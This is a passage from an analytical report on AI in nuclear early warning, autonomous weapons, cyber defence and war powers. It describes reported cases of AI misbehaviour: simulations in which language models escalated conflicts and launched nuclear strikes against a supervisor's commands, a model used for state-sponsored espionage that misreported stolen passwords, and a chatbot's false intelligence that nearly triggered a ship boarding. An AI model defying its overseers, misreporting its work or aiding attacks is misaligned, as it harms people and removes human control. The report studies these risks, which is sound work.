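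Filler argues that any accountability gap comes from the choices of institutions, not from the technology. This goes too far for errors that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, but it is right about a leader who approves a system without trying to understand it. Filler also warns that a commander who refuses to use AI has some responsibility for any civilian deaths the software would have prevented.

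The warning is an argument, not a measurement of how leaders behave. The closest thing to evidence for it is Schwartz and Horowitz's untested suggestion that automating Putin's threat gave British MPs an easier excuse to back down.

Leaders can find this kind of cover without a computer, as Johnson did when he relied on his predecessors' approval of Furtherance. A machine's recommendation could provide similar cover, with the added appeal of seeming objective.

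Filler proposes requiring commanders to explain when and why a system is reliable before they let it take lethal action. A commander might be able to do this for air defence by drawing on tests and past use. For nuclear retaliation, the commander would have to explain how the software would perform in a kind of war that nobody has fought.

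## Does a human in the loop still decide?

If a person had to approve every nuclear launch, someone would always be accountable for it. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly promised some form of human control, but the wording of their statements, which the Arms Control Association has collected, differs in important ways.

### What the pledges cover

In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. Two months later the American Nuclear Posture Review, the government's main statement of nuclear policy, promised to keep a human in the loop for all such actions involved in the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. These actions include interpreting the evidence that an attack is under way, sending the order and launching the weapons.

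In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on something narrower, "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Suppose software interprets the satellite data, reports an attack and drafts three responses, and the president chooses one. This would be consistent with the Biden–Xi statement because a person made the decision, but it would break the 2022 promise unless people also took part in the analysis and the drafting.

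| Statement | Key wording | Does it cover the evidence leaders receive? | Does it cover carrying out the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" | Yes | Yes |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | The same, for the president's decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No | Not expressly |
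| US defence act for fiscal 2025, section 1638 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Not expressly | Yes |
| China, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Unclear | Yes |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Unclear | Unclear |
| United States, May 2026 | "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes, but less fully | Yes, but less fully |
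| Russia, May 2026 | "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear | Unclear |

The principle Congress wrote into section 1638 applies to the steps after the president decides. Even if an AI system supplied everything the president knew about the attack, people would still carry out the order by "positive human actions".

The American promise also changed slightly between 2022 and 2026. The Trump administration's version applies "in all cases", but omits the earlier reference to "all actions critical to" informing and executing the decision. One analyst somewhere in the warning network might be enough to satisfy it. The Arms Control Association treats the new wording as reaffirming the old policy, which is probably what the administration meant. Still, a later government could hand much more of the analysis to software without breaking the promise.

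Russia says that human involvement and judgement play a decisive role, which would be true of Perimeter if the officers in its bunker really had a choice. In December 2024 Russia opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law doesn't define it. The objection is correct, though it also suits a state that dislikes outside limits. Pakistan supports "meaningful human control" but doesn't define it, and France's 2026 report only refers back to the joint promise of 2022. The Association lists no statement from Israel or North Korea. North Korean law calls for an automatic strike if an attack endangers the country's command system.

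Nobody has agreed what any of these phrases require, and the major nuclear states aren't discussing how to put them into practice. The Pentagon's definition of "in the loop" does little to clarify "informing", because it describes an operator who selects and authorises targets, and an officer reading a summary of radar data isn't selecting anything. The promise can't mean that a person checks every step, because computers have processed warning data since the Cold War.

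The governments have also published very little about what they do in practice. When SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, surveyed AI in the nuclear forces of China, India and the United States, it had to rely partly on technical, media and industry reports to work out where each country might be applying human control. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly urged nuclear states to publish policies that would put the principle into effect. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, recounts that the American draft of a wider pledge, a 2023 political declaration on military AI, included the language on nuclear weapons, but the version now published leaves it out.

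Verification would be difficult even with an agreed definition. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether an officer looked at the raw data before briefing the president. Inspectors would need to see the software and watch people use it, but engineers could change it the day after the inspectors left.

### How a decision can pass to software

A president can't read the output of about 250 separate systems in ten minutes, so has to rely on a summary. Software that writes the summary also determines what is left out. In October 1979 the Pentagon's duty officer held off alerting the White House because only one radar had picked up the supposed missile. If a program had combined all the evidence into a single figure, such as a 90% chance of attack, the officer might not have known that only one radar had picked it up.

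Software can also narrow the options. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, warns that leaders with little time could receive a menu of responses devised by algorithms. If the menu contains three strikes and no option to wait, the president chooses a target, but the software has already determined that there will be a strike. Presidents have long chosen from prepared plans, which can fit the event badly, as Furtherance shows. But officers had months to argue over those plans. If software generates the menu during an attack, the president may be the first person to review it.

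Even a reminder can weaken a decision. In the manual mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed, the system would remind the president which response they had chosen in peacetime. A president with four minutes left to decide would probably find it much easier to confirm that choice than to start again.

Speed is already affecting conventional targeting. Maven, the AI platform that American forces use, could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and 5,000 a day afterwards, according to the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson (GZERO Media, 2026). The military maintains that commanders always make the final call. But if the same number of people check five times as many targets, each target gets a fifth of the attention, and Manson says that the ability to cross-check is eroding. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans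 can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a similar complaint from critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026.

### How often do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured it in students flying a simulated aircraft. Some students had a computer that monitored the gauges and signalled when to act. The computer was usually right, but the students could always see the gauges, which were always accurate.

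Students who had the computer missed 41% of the problems it failed to report, compared with 3% for students who had only the gauges. When the computer gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

These figures show how little a human check can add. Suppose warning software is wrong in one case in 100. An independent officer who catches nine errors in ten would reduce the error rate to one in 1,000, but an officer who follows wrong advice 65% of the time would reduce it only to about one in 154. A second officer reading the same summary wouldn't help much.

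Michael Horowitz, who also worked on the Estonia surveys, and Lauren Kahn tested for the same bias in a military setting. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, some with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and people's confidence in themselves also affected the results.

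This suggests that a short introductory course could make an officer worse at supervising AI, because the officer might come to trust the system before understanding it. But the participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers. An officer who has trained for years on one system might do much better, or might find it harder to doubt the system after seeing it work so often.

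Chatbots may make the problem worse because they give fluent reasons for their answers. Defense One (2026) describes research at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton business school in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. Some relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that chatbots that tend to agree with their users gave them false confidence in what they already believed.

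That second finding is especially worrying when a leader already expects an attack. Under RYAN, KGB officers sent Moscow the warning signs it had asked for, and Moscow took them as confirmation, though some officers in London privately thought the exercise was nonsense. A chatbot that tends to agree could produce the same result in one conversation, with no officer involved who might have such doubts.

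### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and got the cargo wrong. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote up the findings in the military's usual format, and commanders began planning to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials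 looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and called off the operation.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon didn't answer its questions. One source said the episode "almost started a war". That is possible but hard to judge, since boarding a ship is several steps short of war, and China might have responded only with protests. Still, the boarding would have been an armed operation, based on false information, against a nuclear power.

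People were in the loop at every stage. An analyst asked the question, commanders planned the operation, and a boarding party would have carried it out. No software could send anyone anywhere. But the one fact that justified the operation came from a chatbot, and the people who acted on it apparently didn't know that.

The report's format helped hide the problem. The analyst's report looked like any other piece of intelligence, just as NORAD's faulty chip in June 1980 put false numbers into a message laid out like a real warning. Using AI a second time improved the report's presentation without checking its claim. The report also drew on public information and intercepted signals, which could have looked like independent evidence, but one chatbot had interpreted both, so a single mistake could affect everything.

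Supporters of human control can fairly count the case as a success, because people did catch the error. Like NORAD's officers, they did so by going back to the evidence behind the conclusion. But they caught it only just before the planned operation, according to the CNN extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). A cargo ship also moves slowly enough to allow a second look, which a president facing a missile attack might not have time for.

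CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces have no joint guidelines for catching them, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. The Pentagon's principles require military AI to be traceable and reliable, but Schuler notes that organisations use different systems and safety procedures. An error that nobody caught might never have reached CNN, so the known cases probably make human checking look better than it is.

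News reports differed on what to blame. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst, while Schuler attributes it to the chatbot. The analyst was responsible for passing on a claim without checking it, but whoever gave analysts the chatbot without a way to verify its answers should also have to explain that decision.

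### The case for AI in early warning

A warning system without AI would not necessarily be safer. The Cold War systems were often wrong, and the people who depended on them were tired, frightened or badly informed. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, argued in 2024 that advanced AI would give American leaders a "decision advantage" and strengthen deterrence. His successor, Richard Correll, told Congress in March 2026 that AI was already integral to the command's mission because it helped people interpret large volumes of data.

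The argument about errors is a good one. Even simple software could have made many of the comparisons that exposed NORAD's false alarms. Modern AI might also catch oddities that no engineer had thought to list, which people used to do better than machines.

AI could also give leaders more time. If officers need four minutes to assess an alarm and software can do the same work in one, the president gains three minutes, which is a lot when the total is less than ten. It would be strange to forbid such a tool in the name of human control when it gives the president time to doubt an alarm.

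The president might not get those minutes. With Maven, much of the time saved went to processing more targets rather than spending longer on each. Kimball also points out that AI that tracks other countries' nuclear forces could make those countries doubt that their weapons would survive, and so tempt them to strike first. A state might therefore gain a few minutes from its own software while its rivals became less willing to wait.

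The software is harder to test than most because nobody has recorded a real nuclear attack. Designers would have to use simulations and false alarms, and a system that dismissed every alarm would have a perfect record on all the real cases so far. An adversary could also feed it false data. Even when the system worked, Shanahan warned in 2025, combining many sources into one picture "may create false confidence in the information". The danger is greatest if the software gives people a single interpretation of all the sensors in place of separate readings that they could check against one another.

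The safest way to use the software is to have it look for reasons an alarm might be false and show officers the evidence. If this leads them to dismiss a real attack, a country with submarines safely at sea can still retaliate, though leaders whose weapons might not survive may prefer software that errs towards alarm. Software that raises alarms by itself is riskier because each alarm adds pressure to act. It could still be useful if officers responded to its alarms only by checking other sensors, and bomber crews didn't start their engines.

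### Giving the pledge some content

The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". In it, Kimball calls on governments to add "firebreaks", barriers that prevent nuclear use without human approval. They would keep early-warning AI physically disconnected from launch systems, agree not to use AI-assisted software to select targets for nuclear war plans or choose new ones during a war, and report regularly to an international group of experts.

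The physical separation is sensible, and it would stop a software fault from launching a missile directly. But it wouldn't have helped with the Chinese ship, because people, not software, passed the chatbot's error to the boarding party. The ban on choosing targets goes further, since it deals with the options a president sees, though neither measure does much about false evidence.

A stricter pledge would require a second confirmation of an attack that had not passed through the same software as the first. The American warning network already compares data from sensors that rely on different physics, but that protection is lost if one program interprets all the data. Briefings could also identify which claims came from AI and let officers see the data behind them. An AI label on the report about the Chinese ship would probably have prompted somebody to check it before the aircraft took off.

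This rule has to apply to more than nuclear systems. The report on the ship came from ordinary military intelligence, which no nuclear pledge clearly covers. But similar intelligence would shape what a president believed about an enemy's intentions in a nuclear crisis. Kimball adds that the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems, which would make it harder to tell where one ends and the other begins.

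**A minimum time to decide.** Governments can give a president more time by not depending on a launch before enemy missiles arrive. Kimball proposes moving away from plans for prompt retaliation, an idea close to Odom's in 1980. The president could then wait for explosions, survivors' reports and perhaps a call from the other side. Without that change, a promise of human judgement may mean only that a person will have a few minutes to agree with a computer. Defenders of launch under attack would reply that waiting weakens deterrence.

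**Freedom to refuse.** Officers also need to be able to reject the software's recommendations without damaging their careers, which Petrov did not feel he had managed after his false alarm. Governments could test this by putting false recommendations into exercises and counting how often officers reject them. Airports already do something similar by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images that security staff watch. If officers accepted nine planted errors out of ten, their approval would mean very little, whatever the official procedure. The exercises would have to run on separate computers, because the false alarm of November 1979 came from test data that reached NORAD's live displays.

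A **fail-safe review** is an independent examination of how an accident, a mistake or an unauthorised person could cause the use of a nuclear weapon. The American defence secretary Dick Cheney commissioned one in 1990 under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for fiscal 2022. For AI, reviewers could trace one false input from the sensor to the president, asking at each step who could notice the error, what evidence that person would have, and how many minutes would be left.

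Secrecy could defeat such a review, as it did when the people studying the American command system couldn't freely discuss Furtherance. The reviewers would need to see every standing instruction, including any that delegates authority, and be independent enough to say so if the system didn't work. Other countries couldn't verify the results, but a government could carry out the review without a treaty or trust in its rivals, and its interest in not starting a nuclear war by mistake should be reason enough to do it.

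## Which conventional and cyber decisions have already been handed to machines?

As far as the public record shows, no state lets software order a nuclear launch, but navies have let computers fire in self-defence for more than 40 years. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun in service since 1980, can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile without an order for each target. The crew decides when to turn on automatic mode and can turn it off.

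Navies let a warship's short-range defensive gun fire on its own mainly because the crew has so little time to react. A missile skimming the sea at 300 metres a second covers 25 kilometres in under 90 seconds, and the horizon may keep the ship's radar from detecting it any sooner. Once the missile is within two kilometres, roughly the gun's effective range, the crew has about seven seconds. The target is also easy to describe, because very little else flies that fast and that low towards a warship. And the gun can only hit things near the ship, which limits the damage from a mistake.

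People can also die when a ship's defenses have to wait for a person to act. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was on standby and never fired.

### Patriot and the Vincennes

Patriot, an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, has a harder task than Phalanx because friendly aircraft fly in the airspace it defends. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members.

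The British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The criteria for that label were broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification equipment gave no reply, probably because of a fault. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so its crew couldn't see the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide, and they followed their rules for self-defence.

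Ten days later Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. In *Army of None*, a 2018 book on autonomous weapons, the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre explains that operators saw a false track of a ballistic missile and readied their launchers without intending to fire. The system fired because it was in automatic mode.

The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later concluded that Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. That might have suited a war with heavy missile attacks, but in this one coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles. Even if the system mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false targets in addition to the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its targets would be friendly aircraft.

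The crew of the cruiser *Vincennes* made the opposite kind of mistake. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf, they shot down an Iran Air passenger jet and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the jet as climbing and sending a civilian identification code. But the captain had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire, and crew members told him that the jet was descending towards the ship and sending a code used by Iranian F-14 fighters. An operator's equipment had probably picked up that code from a military aircraft still on the ground at the airport the jet had left.

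The navy's investigators thought stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort what they saw. Software that compared the aircraft's recorded height and code with those of an attacking fighter might not have fired. A cruder program, set to fire at anything that came too close and didn't answer the radio, would also have shot down the aircraft and killed its passengers.

People gave the order to fire on both the Tornado and the airliner, so a rule requiring human approval would not have saved either. The Tornado's crew would have had a better chance if the battery had been connected to the rest of the air defence network and had used narrower criteria for identifying missiles. The case for automatic fire is therefore strong for a gun defending a ship against missiles but much weaker for a system that has to pick out an enemy in crowded airspace.

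### Can a commander hack back without asking?

Cyber defenders have even less time to react than air defenders, so Feaver and Geers think some automation is inevitable. They argue that their three reasons for nuclear predelegation also apply in cyberspace: speed, surprise and the need for specialists. Antivirus companies were already collecting over 100,000 new samples of malicious code a day in 2011. Leaders also understand hacking less well than bombing. A president can order a sensible air strike without knowing aerodynamics, but could make a bad decision about a cyber attack if confused about how a network works. Instructions written before a crisis would let leaders choose the result they want and leave the method to specialists.

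Two other features of nuclear war don't carry over to cyberwar. One is knowing who attacked. As Feaver and Geers put it, "Ballistic missiles have a return address." Hackers work through other people's computers, in countries that may not help investigators. In 2008 malicious code turned up on the networks of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, after somebody plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop. The Pentagon suspected a foreign intelligence agency but couldn't establish which one. It still responded, by banning flash drives throughout its forces.

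The other difference is that most cyber attacks do far less damage than a nuclear strike would, and victims can often reverse it. A leader can therefore usually wait before responding. Iran may have taken two years to retaliate for Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged its nuclear programme.

Feaver and Geers therefore favour advance permission mainly for defence. They would let commanders take stronger measures only when milder ones can't stop the attack.

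| Response | Does the defender need to know who is responsible? | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Block or discard the hostile traffic | No | Few, since administrators already do this |
| Stop the hostile program on the attacking computer | No, only which computer it is | For the most serious attacks, leaving legitimate programs running |
| Shut down the attacking computer, in extreme cases by physical force | No, only which computer it is | Only if the milder steps are impossible, and with as little other damage as possible |
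| Retaliate on a significant scale | Yes | Positive identification first |

Feaver and Geers suggest that a commander chasing an attacker into a foreign network could collect evidence, but could destroy data or disable machines only if nothing else would stop a grievous attack on the United States. They also suggest telling the computer's administrator and the local police what is happening and why.

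These limits are sensible, but the middle two rows of the table are harder to apply than they look. The attacking computer may belong to a hospital or a water company that does not know a hacker is using it. While the attack continues, a person or program has to find out what else that computer does before switching it off. The rules would also go out of date quickly, as Feaver and Geers acknowledge.

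In 2017 they also expected that a serious counterattack would take so much planning and human skill that predelegation might be unnecessary. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, have weakened that assumption. In November 2025 the American company Anthropic reported that a group it believed the Chinese state was sponsoring had used its Claude model to spy on about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for only a handful of decisions in each operation. Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, an error that wastes a spy's time but could be much more serious in a counterattack.

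Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, considered how AI might change nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and found no single answer about which side would gain. On Lohn's scale of possible AI progress, the first step beyond the status quo is "reliable and independent" AI, followed by expert AI. If progress follows this order, commanders will be able to let software run an operation alone before the software is as good as their best people.

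### Rules for weapons that choose targets

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last reissued in 2023 and due for revision in the second half of 2026. The 2023 version doesn't ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use.

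Defences like Phalanx don't need that special review. The directive exempts weapons that protect crewed ships and bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided that a person supervises them and they target objects, not people. The same reasoning made automatic fire acceptable at sea. The directive also doesn't cover cyber tools, so software that shuts down a foreign power station would not need the review.

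Definitions have been a problem internationally too. According to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025), critics say the definition the United States has given the UN could cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. Other proposals, such as one limited to machines that expand their own abilities beyond what people expect, are so narrow that they exclude nearly everything in use. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would apply extra oversight to any system that needs modern AI to work and helps to decide on lethal force, even if it only gives advice. This would cover software that suggests targets as well as drones that attack them.

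In November 2026 the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. More than 100 states wanted a new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed finishing the negotiations within a year. The convention works by consensus, so one refusal was enough to block the negotiations. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, attributes the failure to Russian objections after an all-night session. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also mentions American opposition. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that the parties agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may have no legal force, and that talks will continue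 until 2028.

A ban on machines that kill without human approval would probably be popular. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, on six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. But respondents didn't reject military AI in general, and those who thought AI was good for society were much more willing to let armies use it. Wider restrictions, such as limits on targeting software, might therefore be less popular.

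### What armies already use

The war in Ukraine has produced the clearest examples of weapons with some ability to choose targets. Russia's Lancet, a drone that crashes into what it attacks, reportedly has AI that can find targets on its own. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also list Ukraine's Saker Scout drone and Turkey's Kargu among AI-enabled systems already in service. Outsiders can rarely tell how often such weapons attack without a person's approval. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues think it would be hard to name any fully autonomous weapon that an army has successfully deployed.

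Software that proposes targets is more common. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. It also reported that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack. The Israeli army replied that its analysts checked every target independently and that the system was only a database for comparing intelligence. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that in 2026 the American military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" against Iran and said people made the final decisions. Jungherr and colleagues cite reports that AI let American forces hit an unprecedented number of targets in a short time, and reports of civilian casualties.

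Neither army says it has delegated the decision to attack. But if the account of Lavender is right, the officers had far less time for each name than the captain of the *Vincennes* had for one aircraft, even though most of their targets posed no immediate danger to them. They had so little time because of the number of targets the army wanted to hit, which is a much weaker reason for haste than an incoming missile.

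### Orders that state a purpose

Armies have long let subordinates act on their own judgment, and some military researchers would extend the practice to machines. Under mission command, which goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, a commander explains the purpose of an operation and the result wanted, sets limits, and lets subordinates choose the method. Hepworth and colleagues propose that a person write the commander's intent and a machine act freely within it.

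Their best argument is that a drone that needs permission for each attack also needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam. Constant supervision also gives up the speed that made the machine worth having. They deny that letting a machine attack without permission would leave nobody responsible, since a chain of human decisions always leads up to its use. They credit the term "meaningful human command" to an earlier paper by Kate Devitt, who suggested writing directives in advance for what a machine may do, much as patients write instructions for their medical care. This is predelegation on a small scale, except that a machine has to apply the instructions.

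Hepworth and colleagues are candid about how well the idea fits. Their comparison, based on earlier work, examines which principles of mission command a machine can meet:

- **Mutual trust:** no. A commander can have confidence in a machine, but the machine can't return it.
- **Shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative:** partly, depending on the situation.
- **Competence and accepting risk:** yes.

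The last answer is too generous, because the commander and the soldiers nearby have to bear a risk that a machine can only calculate. The partial answers matter more, because understanding an order's purpose allows a subordinate to depart from its wording when circumstances change. Eisenhower's nuclear instructions relied on commanders who could do this.

Getto (2026), in *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, draws a warning about AI in military command from the Crimean War. In 1854 Lord Raglan, watching from high ground, ordered his cavalry to stop the Russians from carrying away some guns. The officers in the valley couldn't see those guns, only a fortified battery a mile away. They charged the battery, and 278 of about 670 men were killed or wounded. Getto fears that AI, like Raglan, will send a unit into a trap by recommending a manoeuvre without the unit's view of the ground. Under delegation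 by intent, a person gives the order and a machine receives it, but a vague order could mislead the machine too.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues object more directly that AI can fail abruptly when conditions differ from its training, even if a person would consider the difference trivial. A targeting system that learned to recognise vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert. The army may miss this problem if it tests the system only in places similar to those used in training. A new place can also confuse a soldier, but the soldier usually knows it is new and may ask for help.

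There is also some evidence of AI ignoring orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations in which language models ran a country's foreign policy. All five models in one study escalated conflicts, and some of the 12 models in another launched nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands. Those models are now old, and a written scenario is very different from a weapon with tested limits. The results are a reason to test newer systems for disobedience, but they are little help in estimating how often it would happen.

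Delegation by intent seems reasonable for a task like clearing mines from a marked channel, where the targets are objects, the area is small and the commander can check the work. But an order to stop the enemy from crossing a river requires the machine to judge who is fleeing, who is surrendering and whether a bridge full of civilians is worth destroying, and the commander may learn what it decided only after people are dead.

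### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over limits of this kind reached the American courts. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In the autumn of 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two prohibitions.

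Anthropic objected to the two uses for different reasons. It believed that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. Better technology could resolve that objection. Its objection to surveillance was that AI made possible things "existing law was not written to address". A more reliable model wouldn't remove that concern and might make it worse. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

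The government objected to any company setting the limit. At a meeting on 24 February, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and wrote that decisions about how the military fights belonged to the commander in chief. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies whose products might expose the government to spying or sabotage.

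Anthropic sued in two courts, because the government had used two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, California | For Anthropic, at an early stage |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the designation during the case |
| 27 August | Federal district court, California | For Anthropic on most claims, including unlawful retaliation for its speech |
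| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington | For the government, by two votes to one |

The California court found that Anthropic had no secret access to Claude after the military installed it, and that the government conceded Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. It concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. The appeals court in Washington gave much more weight to the defence secretary's judgement. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the view that using Claude posed a security risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one of the majority judges had worried at the May hearing that the model was "still unpredictable". Unpredictability was also Anthropic's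 reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to do so, because it has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

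The rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier, and neither court had to decide whether a machine should be allowed to kill without approval. In principle, the government has the better argument for setting that limit, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and an army can't let each supplier decide which of its lawful operations go ahead. But a company can reasonably refuse to sell its product for a task it believes the product will fail at, and even the California court agreed that the department could buy elsewhere.

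A supplier's refusal is also a weak safeguard. Anthropic's restrictions existed only in the contract. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see directly how the military used Claude. Under "all lawful uses", the only limits would be those in law, which contains few on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, and the Geneva talks produced no treaty. Congress could set a limit that applied to every supplier and that a defence secretary couldn't change alone.

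## May decisions on war, emergency powers and force at home be delegated?

Congress can set limits for the Pentagon's suppliers, and it also has the power to decide whether the country goes to war. *Reasserting Congressional War Powers* (Ruhl, 2026) argues that the framers of the Constitution gave Congress the exclusive authority to declare war. Presidents could repel sudden attacks, suppress rebellions and command the forces in wars that Congress had authorised. In practice, legislatures have often handed over the decision on war in advance. Governments have done the same with three other decisions: declaring an emergency, using force against a country's own people, and changing who holds authority.

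### Sixty words from 2001

Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the U.S. Congress passed the *Authorization for Use of Military Force* (2001), whose main provision is one sentence of 60 words. It allows the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against the nations, organisations or persons "he determines" carried out or aided the attacks, or harboured those who did.

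According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authorization for Use of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks* (2007), the first White House draft of the authorization would also have let the president "deter and pre-empt any future acts of terrorism or aggression", but legislators refused to give him this open-ended power. But party leaders negotiated the text outside the usual committees, and it passed the Senate by 98 votes to none and the House by 420 to 1. The House rejected a motion that would have made the president report every 60 days on how he was using the authority.

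Congress's rule limited the president's choice of targets, but the limit was much weaker than it looks because Congress let the president judge whom the rule covered.

Many members of Congress thought the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF) allowed force only against groups with a real connection to the September 11 attacks, Goldsmith (2026) recalls in *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF*. Later administrations applied the law to "associated forces" of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, a phrase that does not appear in it. They included Islamic State, which did not exist in 2001, as Responsible Statecraft's *23 years of endless wars is enough* (2024) points out. By 2021 presidents had cited the law to justify action in at least 22 countries, according to a Brown University study quoted by Bomboy (2026) in *Looking Back*.

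The Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobbying group, compared all 30 authorisations of force that Congress had passed since 1789. It found that only the 2001 law had no clear limit on the enemy, the place, the kind of action or the duration. This is slightly unfair about the enemy, since the law ties targets to the September 11 attacks, but the executive branch could decide on its own that a new group qualified.

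Courts restrained some uses of the law. In 2004 the Supreme Court rejected indefinite detention for interrogation, and in 2006 it ruled against the military tribunals the Bush administration had set up. Prisoners brought those cases, but people in a country the United States has just added to its list of battlefields have much less chance of a hearing.

### Why Congress struggled to take it back

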